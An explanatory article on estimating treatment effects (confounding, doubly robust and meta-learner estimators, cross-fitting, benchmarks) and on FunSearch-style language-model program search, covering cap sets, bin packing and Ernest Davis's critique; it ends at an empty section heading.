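# Evolving code for causal-effect estimation with language models, and what FunSearch-style program search has shown

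## Estimating the effect of a treatment

Program search with a language model is a method for writing software automatically. The language model proposes a change to a program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the best-scoring versions become the starting material for further changes. Google DeepMind made the method widely known in 2023 with its FunSearch system. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) applies it to causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with "what if" questions, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure or whether a training course raises wages. The programs in this search are estimators, which are procedures that take data and return an estimate of some quantity. Here the quantity is the effect of a treatment, the field's word for any intervention, medical or not.

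### Potential outcomes

Take the training course. Each person has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, what they would earn after taking the course, and $Y(0)$, what they would earn without it. The individual treatment effect (ITE) of person $i$ is the difference between them, $\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Only one of the two earnings figures ever comes about. If $T_i$ equals 1 for people who take the course and 0 for everyone else, the outcome in the data is

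$$Y_i = T_i\,Y_i(1) + (1 - T_i)\,Y_i(0).$$

The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. More data of the same kind does not solve it. Suppose that in a very large trial, half of the trained people and half of the untrained people end up with a job. The course may have changed nothing for anyone, or it may have led to a job for everyone who would otherwise have had none and left everyone else without one. The data would be the same in both cases, though the individual effects are all zero in the first and all plus or minus one in the second. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, state formally that no dataset can identify an individual effect without strong additional assumptions.

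Average effects are easier to estimate. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference between outcomes with and without the treatment across a whole population, $\mathrm{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, and it is zero in both stories above. The effect on the treated is the same average over only the people who received the treatment, $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$. A ministry needs the effect on the treated to find out whether last year's course helped its participants, and the ATE when considering whether to enroll everybody.

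The conditional average treatment effect is the mean effect among people who share the characteristics $x$. Künzel and colleagues show that the estimate of it with the lowest squared error is also the best estimate of the ITE by that measure, because the recorded characteristics can't predict the rest of a person's effect. A program that returns "individual effects" is therefore estimating averages over similar people.

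### Confounding

Suppose a course would raise the yearly earnings of each of 200 people by $2,000. Half of them have recent work experience.

| | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work (100 people) | 20 people, earning 32 | 80 people, earning 30 |
| No recent work (100 people) | 80 people, earning 12 | 20 people, earning 10 |

The trained people earn (20 × 32 + 80 × 12) / 100 = 16 on average, and the untrained earn (80 × 30 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 26. The raw difference of −10 makes the course look harmful because the course mostly enrolled people who would have earned little anyway. Recent work is a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome.

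Comparing treated and untreated people within each group removes the distortion. Among people with recent work the difference is 32 − 30 = 2, and among the others it is 12 − 10 = 2. Each group makes up half the population, so the average effect is 2.

Weighting is another way to get the same estimate. The propensity score, which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983, is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, $e(x) = P(T = 1 \mid X = x)$. Here it is 0.2 for people with recent work and 0.8 for the others. Each trained person gets the weight $1/e$. The 20 trained people with recent work count five times each, so they represent all 100 people with recent work. The 80 trained people without recent work count 1.25 times each, so they represent all 100 people without it. The weighted mean for trained people is (100 × 32 + 100 × 12) / 200 = 22.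 Untrained people get the weight $1/(1-e)$, which is 1.25 with recent work and 5 without, and their weighted mean is (100 × 30 + 100 × 10) / 200 = 20. The difference is again +2.

Both calculations rely on two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment is as good as random. Overlap means that every kind of person has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If the course had enrolled all 100 people without recent work, the table would have nobody to compare them with. A randomized experiment satisfies both assumptions by design, because a coin flip is unrelated to anything about the person, recorded or not. Outside experiments, unconfoundedness is a matter of judgment, whether the estimator is evolved or handmade. If more motivated people sign up and nobody measured motivation, the table looks the same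 but the answer is wrong. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, stress that such assumptions are untestable by nature and must come from knowledge of the subject.

(The ATE and the effect on the treated coincide in this example because everyone gains 2. If people without recent work gained 6 instead, the ATE would be 4, while the effect on the treated would be (20 × 2 + 80 × 6) / 100 = 5.2.)

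### Estimators of an average effect

With a single yes-or-no characteristic, simple arithmetic on the cell averages is enough to estimate the effect. Real datasets have dozens of characteristics, and no two people match on all of them, so models have to replace the averages. A nuisance model is a model of the outcome or of treatment assignment that an estimator needs in order to estimate the effect, but that is not of interest in itself.

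Outcome regression extends the like-with-like comparison by fitting a model that predicts earnings from characteristics and treatment. It uses the model to predict each person's earnings with and without the course, then averages the differences to estimate the course's effect. Any systematic error in the model carries over into that estimate.

Inverse propensity weighting extends the weighting calculation by replacing the counted shares with a fitted propensity model. It can be unreliable when propensities are small, because a treated person with a score of 0.01 counts a hundred times and a handful of such people can determine the result. Many implementations therefore clip extreme scores.

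Doubly robust estimation combines the two by starting from the outcome model's predictions and correcting them with the propensity-weighted prediction errors. Suppose the outcome model in the example is useless and predicts earnings of 20 for everybody, trained or not, so it estimates an effect of 0. Its errors for the trained are +12 (recent work) and −8 (none), which average to +2 after weighting. Its errors for the untrained are +10 and −10, which average to 0. The correction is 2 − 0 = 2, which makes the final estimate right. If the outcome model is perfect, all the errors are zero, and even absurd weights don't change the estimate. The estimate is therefore right if either model is right. Usually both are slightly wrong, and the remaining error then behaves roughly like the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either. The most common version is called augmented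 inverse propensity weighting (AIPW).

Difference-in-differences needs outcomes from before and after the treatment. Say the trained people went from 10 to 15 while the untrained went from 20 to 22. The trained gained 5 and the untrained gained 2, so the estimated effect on the treated is 3. The groups may start at different levels, even for reasons that nobody recorded, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the course the trained would also have gained 2.

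These recipes leave the choice of nuisance models open, and that choice can matter as much as the recipe. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a hospital stay adds to a household's out-of-pocket medical spending, using a doubly robust form of difference-in-differences on 656 American households. For one group of households, in the survey round after admission, the estimate was 2,534 with linear and logistic nuisance models and 937 with random forests (large collections of decision trees), each with a standard error a little over 400. The true effect is unknown, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is better.

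### Estimators of effects that vary

Deciding whom to treat requires estimating how the effect varies between people, not just its average. Several standard methods for this are meta-learners, which split the problem into ordinary prediction tasks and let the analyst use any regression method for each.

The T-learner ("T" for two) fits one outcome model to the treated, $\hat\mu_1$, and another to the untreated, $\hat\mu_0$, and estimates the effect as $\hat\tau(x) = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x)$. Because the two models are fitted to separate data, their errors need not cancel. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated people. The treatment has no effect, but outcomes follow a jagged curve, and 90% of people on one side of the range of $x$ are treated, compared with 10% on the other. Each model fits poorly where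 it has little data, so the estimated effect is wiggly even though the true effect is zero.

The X-learner, which Künzel and colleagues introduced, reuses the T-learner's two models. For each treated person it subtracts the predicted untreated outcome from the real one, $Y_i - \hat\mu_0(X_i)$. For each untreated person it subtracts the real outcome from the predicted treated one, $\hat\mu_1(X_i) - Y_i$. Both results are guesses at individual effects. It then fits one model to the guesses from the treated group, $\hat\tau_1$, and another to those from the untreated group, $\hat\tau_0$, and combines them:

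$$\hat\tau(x) = g(x)\,\hat\tau_0(x) + \bigl(1 - g(x)\bigr)\,\hat\tau_1(x).$$

The weight $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and Künzel and colleagues recommend using an estimate of the propensity score for it. When treated people are rare, the propensity score is small, so nearly all the weight falls on $\hat\tau_1$. That model depends on $\hat\mu_0$, which was fitted to data from many untreated people.

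The DR-learner builds on the doubly robust calculation, which yields a corrected effect for each person that is far too noisy to use alone but right on average. Kennedy's version fits a model that predicts these "pseudo-outcomes" from the characteristics, using separate data for the nuisance models. Across 500 simulations of the jagged-curve example, this reduced the squared bias by a factor of up to 100 compared with plain subtraction.

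The R-learner of Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, works with residuals, meaning what is left after prediction. It fits $\hat m(x)$, the expected outcome given characteristics while ignoring treatment, and the propensity $\hat e(x)$. Then it looks for the effect function that makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\bigr) - \bigl(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\bigr)\,\tau(X_i)\Bigr]^2$$

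as small as possible, usually with a penalty on complicated functions. In the training example, people with recent work earn 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 30 = 30.4 on average. A trained person among them earns 1.6 more than that and has a treatment residual of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. An untrained one earns 0.4 less with a treatment residual of −0.2, and the ratio is 2 again. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) prefers this method to the DR-learner when the true effect is simple, because the DR-learner divides by the propensity and small propensities inflate the values it has to fit.

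*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced causal forests, a purpose-built method rather than a meta-learner. A causal tree splits people by their characteristics into small groups, or leaves, until those in a leaf are alike enough to resemble a tiny randomized experiment. The effect in a leaf is the mean outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members, and the forest averages over many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Each tree is "honest", meaning that it uses one part of its sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects in the leaves. Otherwise the tree would tend to split wherever chance had produced a large difference, and then treat that difference as an effect.

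Künzel and colleagues compared the S-, T- and X-learners in a wide range of simulations. The X-learner did well overall, but no method was best in every simulation. The S-learner, which fits a single model with the treatment as one more input, has an advantage when the treatment has no effect. The T-learner has an advantage when treated and untreated outcomes follow unrelated patterns.

### Cross-fitting

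Honesty is one way to address overfitting, which affects every estimator with flexible nuisance models. If a doubly robust estimator's outcome model has memorized the data, its errors on that data are all zero. The correction, which is computed from those errors, is then also zero, however badly the model would predict outcomes for new people. Ahrens and colleagues call the milder, more common form of this problem overfitting bias.

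Cross-fitting ensures that each person's nuisance predictions come from models that were not trained on that person's data. The analyst randomly divides the sample into $K$ parts, often five or ten. For each part, the analyst trains the nuisance models on the other $K - 1$ parts and uses them to make predictions for the part left out. The effect estimate then uses everybody in the sample. A single split into two halves would also keep training and prediction separate, but would leave half the data unused at each step.

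Cross-fitting can greatly improve estimates. In one simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, the treatment had no effect, and only six of the 200 candidate instruments (variables that shift the treatment but influence the outcome only through it) carried any signal. Boosted trees without cross-fitting gave an average estimate of 0.37, and their 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in all 1,000 runs. With cross-fitting, the average error was −0.02 and the intervals contained zero in 96% of runs.

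The estimate changes slightly depending on how the data are randomly split. In the hospital data, five splits gave estimates between 3,204 and 3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. Ahrens and colleagues advise repeating the procedure several times and reporting the median estimate.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers can check an ordinary prediction model by hiding some of the outcomes, predicting them, and measuring the errors. Wager and Athey point out that this is generally impossible for treatment effects, because the true effects are missing from the hidden data too. Researchers can instead test whether an estimator reproduces an experiment's result from non-experimental data. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training program. He replaced the experiment's control group with people from unrelated surveys, and the regression methods of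 the day gave very different answers from the experiment.

Each such comparison gives only one answer, the average effect. Fully simulated data can provide any number of answers, but *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that they often oversimplify how the world works. Most researchers compromise with semi-synthetic benchmarks, which combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. The simulation's author knows both potential outcomes for every person and can generate as many versions of the dataset, called replicates, as needed.

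Ahrens and colleagues built a simulation in which the true effect is known. They began with 9,915 real observations of household finances and asked whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan, raises a household's assets. They fitted random forests to the real data to model who is eligible and how assets depend on eligibility and household characteristics. Then they kept the households' characteristics, drew a new eligibility status for each household from the fitted probabilities, and drew new assets from the fitted model plus random noise. The ATE in the simulated data is about 6,889 dollars, so an estimator's error can be measured.

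Three measures recur in such comparisons. Let $d_i$ be the error for person $i$, the estimated individual effect minus the true one. √PEHE (the letters stand for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect") squares these errors, averages them over all $N$ people and takes the root:

$$\sqrt{\text{PEHE}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}{N}}.$$

Lower is better, and the units are those of the outcome, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. The ATE error compares only the average estimate with the average truth, so errors in opposite directions cancel:

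$$\text{ATE error} = \left|\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N}\right|.$$

An estimator can estimate the average effect well and individual effects badly. If the true effect is 2 for everybody and a program returns 5 for half the people and −1 for the rest, its ATE error is 0 and its √PEHE is 3.

Coverage concerns the intervals that an estimator reports around its answer. Over $R$ replicates with true effects $\tau_r^{*}$ and reported intervals $[L_r, U_r]$, it is the share of intervals that contain the truth:

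$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of replicates with } L_r \le \tau_r^{*} \le U_r}{R}.$$

A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Higher coverage is not better, because any interval contains the truth if it is wide enough. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) compares three estimators on 100 replicates of a semi-synthetic benchmark about premature infants. Their squared errors were almost the same, between 2.1 and 2.3, but the 95% intervals contained the truth 42% of the time for outcome regression, 73% for the doubly robust estimator, and 99% for propensity weighting. The propensity weighting intervals were nearly eight times as wide as those from outcome regression.

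In the 401(k) simulation the doubly robust estimator did much better. Over 10,000 replicates, Ahrens and colleagues found:

| Estimator | Bias in dollars, with cross-fitting | Bias, without | Coverage of 95% intervals, with cross-fitting | Coverage, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 595 | 644 | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 756 | 747 | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Doubly robust (AIPW) | 47 | 142 | 94.5% | 91.1% |

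Cross-fitting hardly helps the two simpler estimators, mainly because errors in the nuisance models pass directly into their estimates. The comparison even favors them, since their intervals use a measure of spread that is available only in a simulation. However, the benchmark used random forests both to generate the outcomes and as the nuisance models, which is a closer match than real data would offer.

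That kind of match is a concern for semi-synthetic benchmarks in general, because their designers decide how outcomes depend on characteristics. *Position* (2025) argues that the simulation can contain only what its designer knows how to model. *CausalProfiler* (2025) cites evidence that even minor changes to the simulated process can greatly change how methods rank. A low √PEHE therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the estimator.

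Despite these limits, estimation is an attractive target for automation, and Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that an estimator is a short program made of interchangeable parts. The baseline programs in their study have a median length of 54 lines. The parts depend on the strategy. Plain outcome regression has no propensity model, while a doubly robust estimator combines an outcome model with a propensity model, often adds a clipping rule for extreme propensity scores, and may build an interval around the estimate. Four outcome models, three propensity models, three clipping rules and three kinds of interval give 108 versions of the doubly robust strategy alone, without any new components. The second reason is that a semi-synthetic benchmark can score each program without a human judge.

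## How FunSearch pairs a language model with an evolutionary loop

If a computer can score programs automatically, it can look for better ones through evolutionary search, a method inspired by biology. The search keeps a population of candidate solutions. It picks parents, favoring those with high scores (selection), makes altered copies of them (mutation) or combines several into one (crossover), scores the offspring, and repeats. Many versions split the population into islands that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange members, so that an early success on one island doesn't crowd out different ideas on the others.

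Genetic programming applies this recipe to computer programs. It has long struggled with mutation because a small random change to a program often changes its behavior completely, as Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evolution through Large Models*. A small change to the numbers in a neural network usually changes its behavior only a little. Researchers also have to choose by hand which functions, variables and control structures the search may use. Human programmers make several connected, purposeful edits at once, and public code repositories contain many records of such edits.

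Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI therefore let a language model write the mutations. They trained the model on diffs, which record a change to a file together with the programmer's short description of the change. To mutate a program, the system gives the model the program and a description such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model writes the change. As a test, the team planted up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a division by three) in a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. A single mutation had to fix every bug. Random mutation never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts, but the diff model did, with only 300 million parameters. In the main experiment, the search started from one mediocre handwritten program and produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which builds a walking robot in a two-dimensional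 simulation.

*Language Model Crossover* (2023) used the same robot task but put several parent programs in each prompt, so that the model could combine them in its continuation. With a 6-billion-parameter model, about 30% of the offspring were valid robots.

FunSearch, short for searching in the function space, combined these pieces in a larger search and applied it to open problems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) explains it mainly through the cap set problem in combinatorics.

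### Cap sets and the fixed skeleton

The cap set problem concerns strings of $n$ digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 110, 111 and 112 form a line, and so do 012, 120 and 201. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each length $n$, which mathematicians call the dimension.

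In dimension 2, the largest cap set has four of the nine strings, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Dimension 4 corresponds to the card game SET, where a player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without a "set" among them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6. Dimension 8 has 6,561 strings, and Dean and Naibo calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) that there are more than $10^{1975}$ collections of them to check.

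In FunSearch, researchers write a skeleton, a program that stays fixed except for one function, and the language model writes new versions of only that function. For cap sets, it is a priority function, which takes a string and returns a number. The skeleton computes this number for every string. It then adds the string with the highest number to the set, removes every string that would complete a line with two members of the set, and repeats until no strings are left.

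Every priority function that runs therefore yields a valid cap set. A bad function yields a small set, but the set can't contain a line, because the skeleton excludes any string that would complete one. Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, a talk by one of the system's developers, gives this guarantee as one reason for the skeleton, and another is that the model doesn't have to rewrite routine code.

The seed program, from which the search starts, returns 0 for every string. With all strings tied, the skeleton goes through them in dictionary order and keeps exactly those that contain only 0s and 1s. It rejects any string with a 2 because that string forms a line with two earlier ones, made by replacing all its 2s with 0s or with 1s. For example, 112 forms a line with 110 and 111. There are $2^n$ strings of only 0s and 1s, so in dimension 8 the search starts from a cap set of 256 strings. The scorer,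 the fixed code that runs a candidate program and returns its score, counts the strings in the set.

### One turn of the loop

FunSearch stores programs that run successfully in an archive and draws the parents for later prompts from it. The archive has ten islands, each of which starts with a copy of the seed program.

FunSearch begins each turn by choosing an island at random and drawing two programs from it, favoring high scorers. It puts both in a prompt, first the weaker one, named `priority_v0`, then the stronger one, named `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of a new function, `priority_v2`, and the language model writes the body. Showing two examples in order of quality is meant to let the model generalize from the patterns they share. Two examples worked better than one, and more than two added little.

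Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model with extra training on code, and did not train it further on their problems. They chose a fast model over a better, slower one because the search needs many samples. The model writes four new functions for each prompt. An evaluator runs each function in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, and discards any that crash, exceed the limits or call one of the earlier versions.

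A new program joins the island its parents came from. There, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by their score pattern, the list of their scores on all test inputs. For cap sets the inputs are dimensions, so two programs that build sets of equal size in every tested dimension share a cluster, however different their code. To pick a parent, FunSearch first draws a cluster and then a program within it. A thousand programs with identical scores thus compete for one place instead of swamping the island. The probability of drawing cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, is

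$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of programs on the island, $T_0 = 0.1$ and $N = 30{,}000$. The "temperature" $T$ controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. At 0.1, a cluster that leads another by 0.1 points is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to come up, and at 0.05 it is 7.4 times as likely. $T$ falls toward zero as the island fills up, then jumps back to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. If the scores are raw set sizes, a lead of one string already means a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so nearly every draw goes to the leading cluster.

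Within a cluster, FunSearch favors shorter programs.

FunSearch evolves programs on ten islands, which amount to ten smaller experiments running in parallel. Every four hours it wipes the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores and restarts each from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island. The resets end experiments that have got stuck and give their computing time to descendants of better ones.

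The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* lists the settings for the cap set runs:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Copies of the language model | 15 |
| Earlier programs in each prompt | 2 |
| New programs from each prompt | 4 |
| Evaluators | 140 |
| Limits for each program | 30 seconds, 2 GB of memory |
| Islands | 10 |
| Time between resets | 4 hours |

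The results took on the order of a million samples, and one of the larger searches about two million. The team estimated that a two-million-sample run with the open model StarCoder would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers, and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

### The cap set records

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, compared with the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, so a single run would most likely have missed it.

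Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If $c_n$ is the largest size in dimension $n$, then $c_n$ grows roughly like $C^n$, where $C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$ is the capacity. The strings of 0s and 1s form a cap set of size $2^n$, so $C$ is at least 2, and it can't exceed 3 because there are only $3^n$ strings in total. Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2017 that $C$ is at most 2.756.

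Any cap set gives a lower bound on the growth rate $C$, because joining every string of one cap set to every string of another yields a cap set in the combined dimension. The new record in dimension 8 gives $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$. An older cap set of 112 strings in dimension 6 gives $112^{1/6} \approx 2.196$, so the new record did not improve the lower bound.

To improve the growth rate, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones more efficiently. An admissible set is also a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Its strings all have the same number of nonzero digits, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three strings must have a position where their digits are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. The same greedy approach works with a different check. For strings of length 12 with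 seven nonzero digits, FunSearch found a complete admissible set of 792 strings, one for each way to place the nonzero digits. After the researchers studied the program that built this set and narrowed the search, FunSearch found larger sets.

| Year | Lower bound on $C$ | Who or what |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn |
| 2004 | 2.2174 | Edel |
| 2023 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2184 | FunSearch, strings of length 12 |
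| 2023 | 2.2195 | FunSearch, length 15, narrowed search |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, length 24, narrowed search |

Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* had made the first improvement in nearly 20 years, with the help of a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for solving logical constraints. FunSearch's improvement was more than three times as large, though tiny next to the remaining gap to the upper bound of 2.756. The gain compounds with dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions, raising the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the guaranteed cap set about 2.7 times as large.

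These searches were much more reliable than the one in dimension 8. All 15 runs on admissible sets beat Tyrrell's bound. Three of five runs completed the set for length 12, and two of five completed the set for length 15.

Ernest Davis's critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), gives figures from a member of the FunSearch team for the best run on length 15. The complete set has 3,003 strings, and the seed program's set was 1,161 short. The best set was 468 short after 840 calls to the language model. After 88,548 calls, about 5% of the total, it was 75 short, so 94% of the gap had closed. It was complete after 1,732,100 calls.

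Others have since beaten the 2.2202 record. *X-evolve* (2025), another search with a language model, reached 2.2203, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites a further lower bound that Naslund announced in September 2026. Repeating the 512 result with a newer model would prove little, because *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out that any model trained after the FunSearch paper came out may have the winning program in its training data.

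### Why search for a program instead of the set

The admissible set behind the 2.2202 bound contains 237,984 strings, and the priority function that generates it is about 15 lines long. A search over sets must get each string right, but a single edit to a priority function changes the order of all the strings, so a search over priority functions can reach large, regular sets in a few steps. This only helps if good solutions are regular enough to have a short description. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that most problems people care about are like that, but nobody knew in advance whether cap sets were. Alex Novikov, one of the developers, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the team had been unsure and that the search's success was a surprise.

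The supplement compares FunSearch with a modern SAT solver on admissible sets. The team ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver completed the set for length 9 but failed at length 10. With extra constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, it got as far as length 11. FunSearch completed length 12 without such help.

People can also read a program, which is how the researchers got from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The winning function for length 12 looped over the 12 positions of a string, but used each position only through its remainder after division by four. This put the positions into four groups of three, such as 0, 4 and 8, and rotating the digits within a group left a string's priority unchanged. To see the pattern more clearly, the team had FunSearch evolve the function further, with a tiny penalty for every string left out of the set despite having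 a higher priority than some member. The new function was longer but easier to follow.

The researchers then confirmed that the set itself, not just the priority function, stayed the same under these rotations. They rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry, which made the search space far smaller and let the search handle longer strings. Fewer than 1% of the complete sets for length 12 have the symmetry, yet all three successful runs had produced one that did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the search's bias toward concise programs and to patterns that language models learn from human code.

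The researchers also found a pattern in the record set in dimension 8. The skeleton adds strings in order of priority, and the first 128 it added contained no 0s. There are 256 strings of length 8 without a 0, so the program had chosen half of them. Its code compared the digits in three pairs of mirrored positions, and the 128 strings were exactly those in which at least two of the three pairs match. The remaining 384 strings followed similar rules, and the researchers could write out the whole set as an explicit construction. It resembles the Hill cap, the 112-string set in dimension 6 that mathematicians have known since the 1970s.

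### Packing bins

Evolving an estimator is more like FunSearch's other main application, online bin packing, than like its search for cap sets. A packing rule, like an estimator, must also work on cases not used in the search, whereas a cap set only has to be found once.

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. Starting with best fit as the seed program, FunSearch evolved a function that scores each bin, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

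For one set of tests, the team evolved rules on 20 simulated sequences of 120 items, chose the best rule using 20 other sequences of 250 items, and tested it on four public datasets, OR1 to OR4, whose sequences range from 120 to 1,000 items. For another set of tests, it drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads, with 5,000 items per sequence in the search and up to 100,000 in the tests. The team scored each rule by the percentage by which its bin count exceeded a theoretical minimum for packing with all items known in advance.

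| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The best rule for the OR datasets fills a bin when the fit is very tight and otherwise leaves space that later items can use. It scores each bin by the gap that would remain after adding the item. A gap of 2 or less scores 4. The score falls to 0.9 for a gap of 8 or 9, then rises to 0.99 for gaps above 21. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the choice is between a bin with 58 units left and one with 90. Best fit picks the first and leaves a gap of 18, which no later item can fill because the smallest item in these datasets is 20. The evolved rule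 scores the gap of 18 at 0.98 and the gap of 50 at 0.99, so it picks the roomier bin.

The margin on the Weibull data is large and doesn't depend on one lucky run. Ten separate runs averaged 0.44% on the 10,000-item test, with a spread of 0.11 points, and all ten beat both standard rules. The 0.32% in the table is a little better than a typical run. The longer test sequences contain the same kind of items as the sequences in the search, so they show that a rule carries over to new and longer sequences, but they don't show whether it works on different mixes of sizes. Later tests on a wider range of instances were less favorable. Earlier researchers had already evolved packing rules with genetic programming. Their rules matched best fit, and in one case beat it by using a memory of past items, but the researchers had to define the building blocks by hand.

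### Davis's review and the replies

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review in January 2024, when the press was reporting that a language model had solved a famous open problem. He thought the excitement was unwarranted. His main point is that the language model does very little mathematics. It repeatedly receives two functions and writes a third, without being given the problem or how the rest of the program uses its answer, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability.

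Part of Davis's argument is probably too strong. The cap set skeleton opens with the description "Finds large cap sets", and according to the paper, the prompt keeps the skeleton's structure and drops only the other functions. The model therefore most likely saw the name of the problem, though not the greedy procedure. On the larger point, the developers agree with Davis. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the model makes little use of context and is better seen as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Novikov described the models as very simple and credited the creativity to "hill climbing in the code space". Davis is right about the headlines, but his argument does not affect the results, since anyone can check that the 512 strings contain no line.

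Davis also thought the method would apply to few problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say it works best when candidates can be scored quickly, the score reflects partial improvements, and only one part of a program skeleton has to evolve. They consider theorem proving a poor fit because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof. Davis suspects that "works best" should read "works at all", and adds that the chosen skeleton can succeed only if a suitable function exists, which people can rarely know beforehand. Those conditions have held up better than his forecast that FunSearch would remain among the "most niche and least promising" uses of AI in mathematics. By 2026, according to Fawzi, researchers were applying the approach very widely, and its successor AlphaEvolve had helped with hundreds of mathematical problems.

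Davis is more persuasive on the theory of why FunSearch works. The paper suggests, "in a loose sense", that FunSearch looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Davis replies that a program of about 40 lines, roughly the length of FunSearch's skeleton and priority function together, could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. FunSearch doesn't produce that program because it would take far too long to run. It is more accurate to say that the search favors short programs that finish within 30 seconds.

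Davis found the skeleton surprisingly crude because it fixes all priorities at the start and never reconsiders a choice. He would have tried more sophisticated search procedures with simpler priority functions. The supplement reports that the team tried letting the priority depend on the strings already in the set and got no improvement, but it doesn't report any attempts at the other search procedures Davis lists.

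He also asks whether the team tried FunSearch on other problems and left out the failures. The paper reports how many runs fell short on the problems it covers, such as 136 of 140 in dimension 8, but not whether there were problems on which every run failed. Without that information, we can't tell from the published successes how often the method works on a new problem.

Davis considers the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, 99.99% of the credit. People had to recognize the pattern, prove that it could generate larger sets and rewrite the skeleton. But FunSearch had found the symmetric sets before anyone knew to look for them, and neither the 512 record nor the first improvement in the capacity bound depended on the symmetry.

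Dean and Naibo criticize FunSearch from the philosophy of mathematics as a refined form of brute force that generates candidates and tests them. They argue that such methods can settle only questions of a simple logical form. They also wrote in 2024 that they knew of no high-profile open question that computers had resolved. That is out of date, since Dharna and colleagues report that AI systems have now solved some important open problems autonomously, but Dean and Naibo's description of FunSearch's limits still holds. FunSearch can show that a cap set of size 512 exists in dimension 8 by producing one, but it cannot show that a cap set of size 513 is impossible.

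## What AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve changed in the loop

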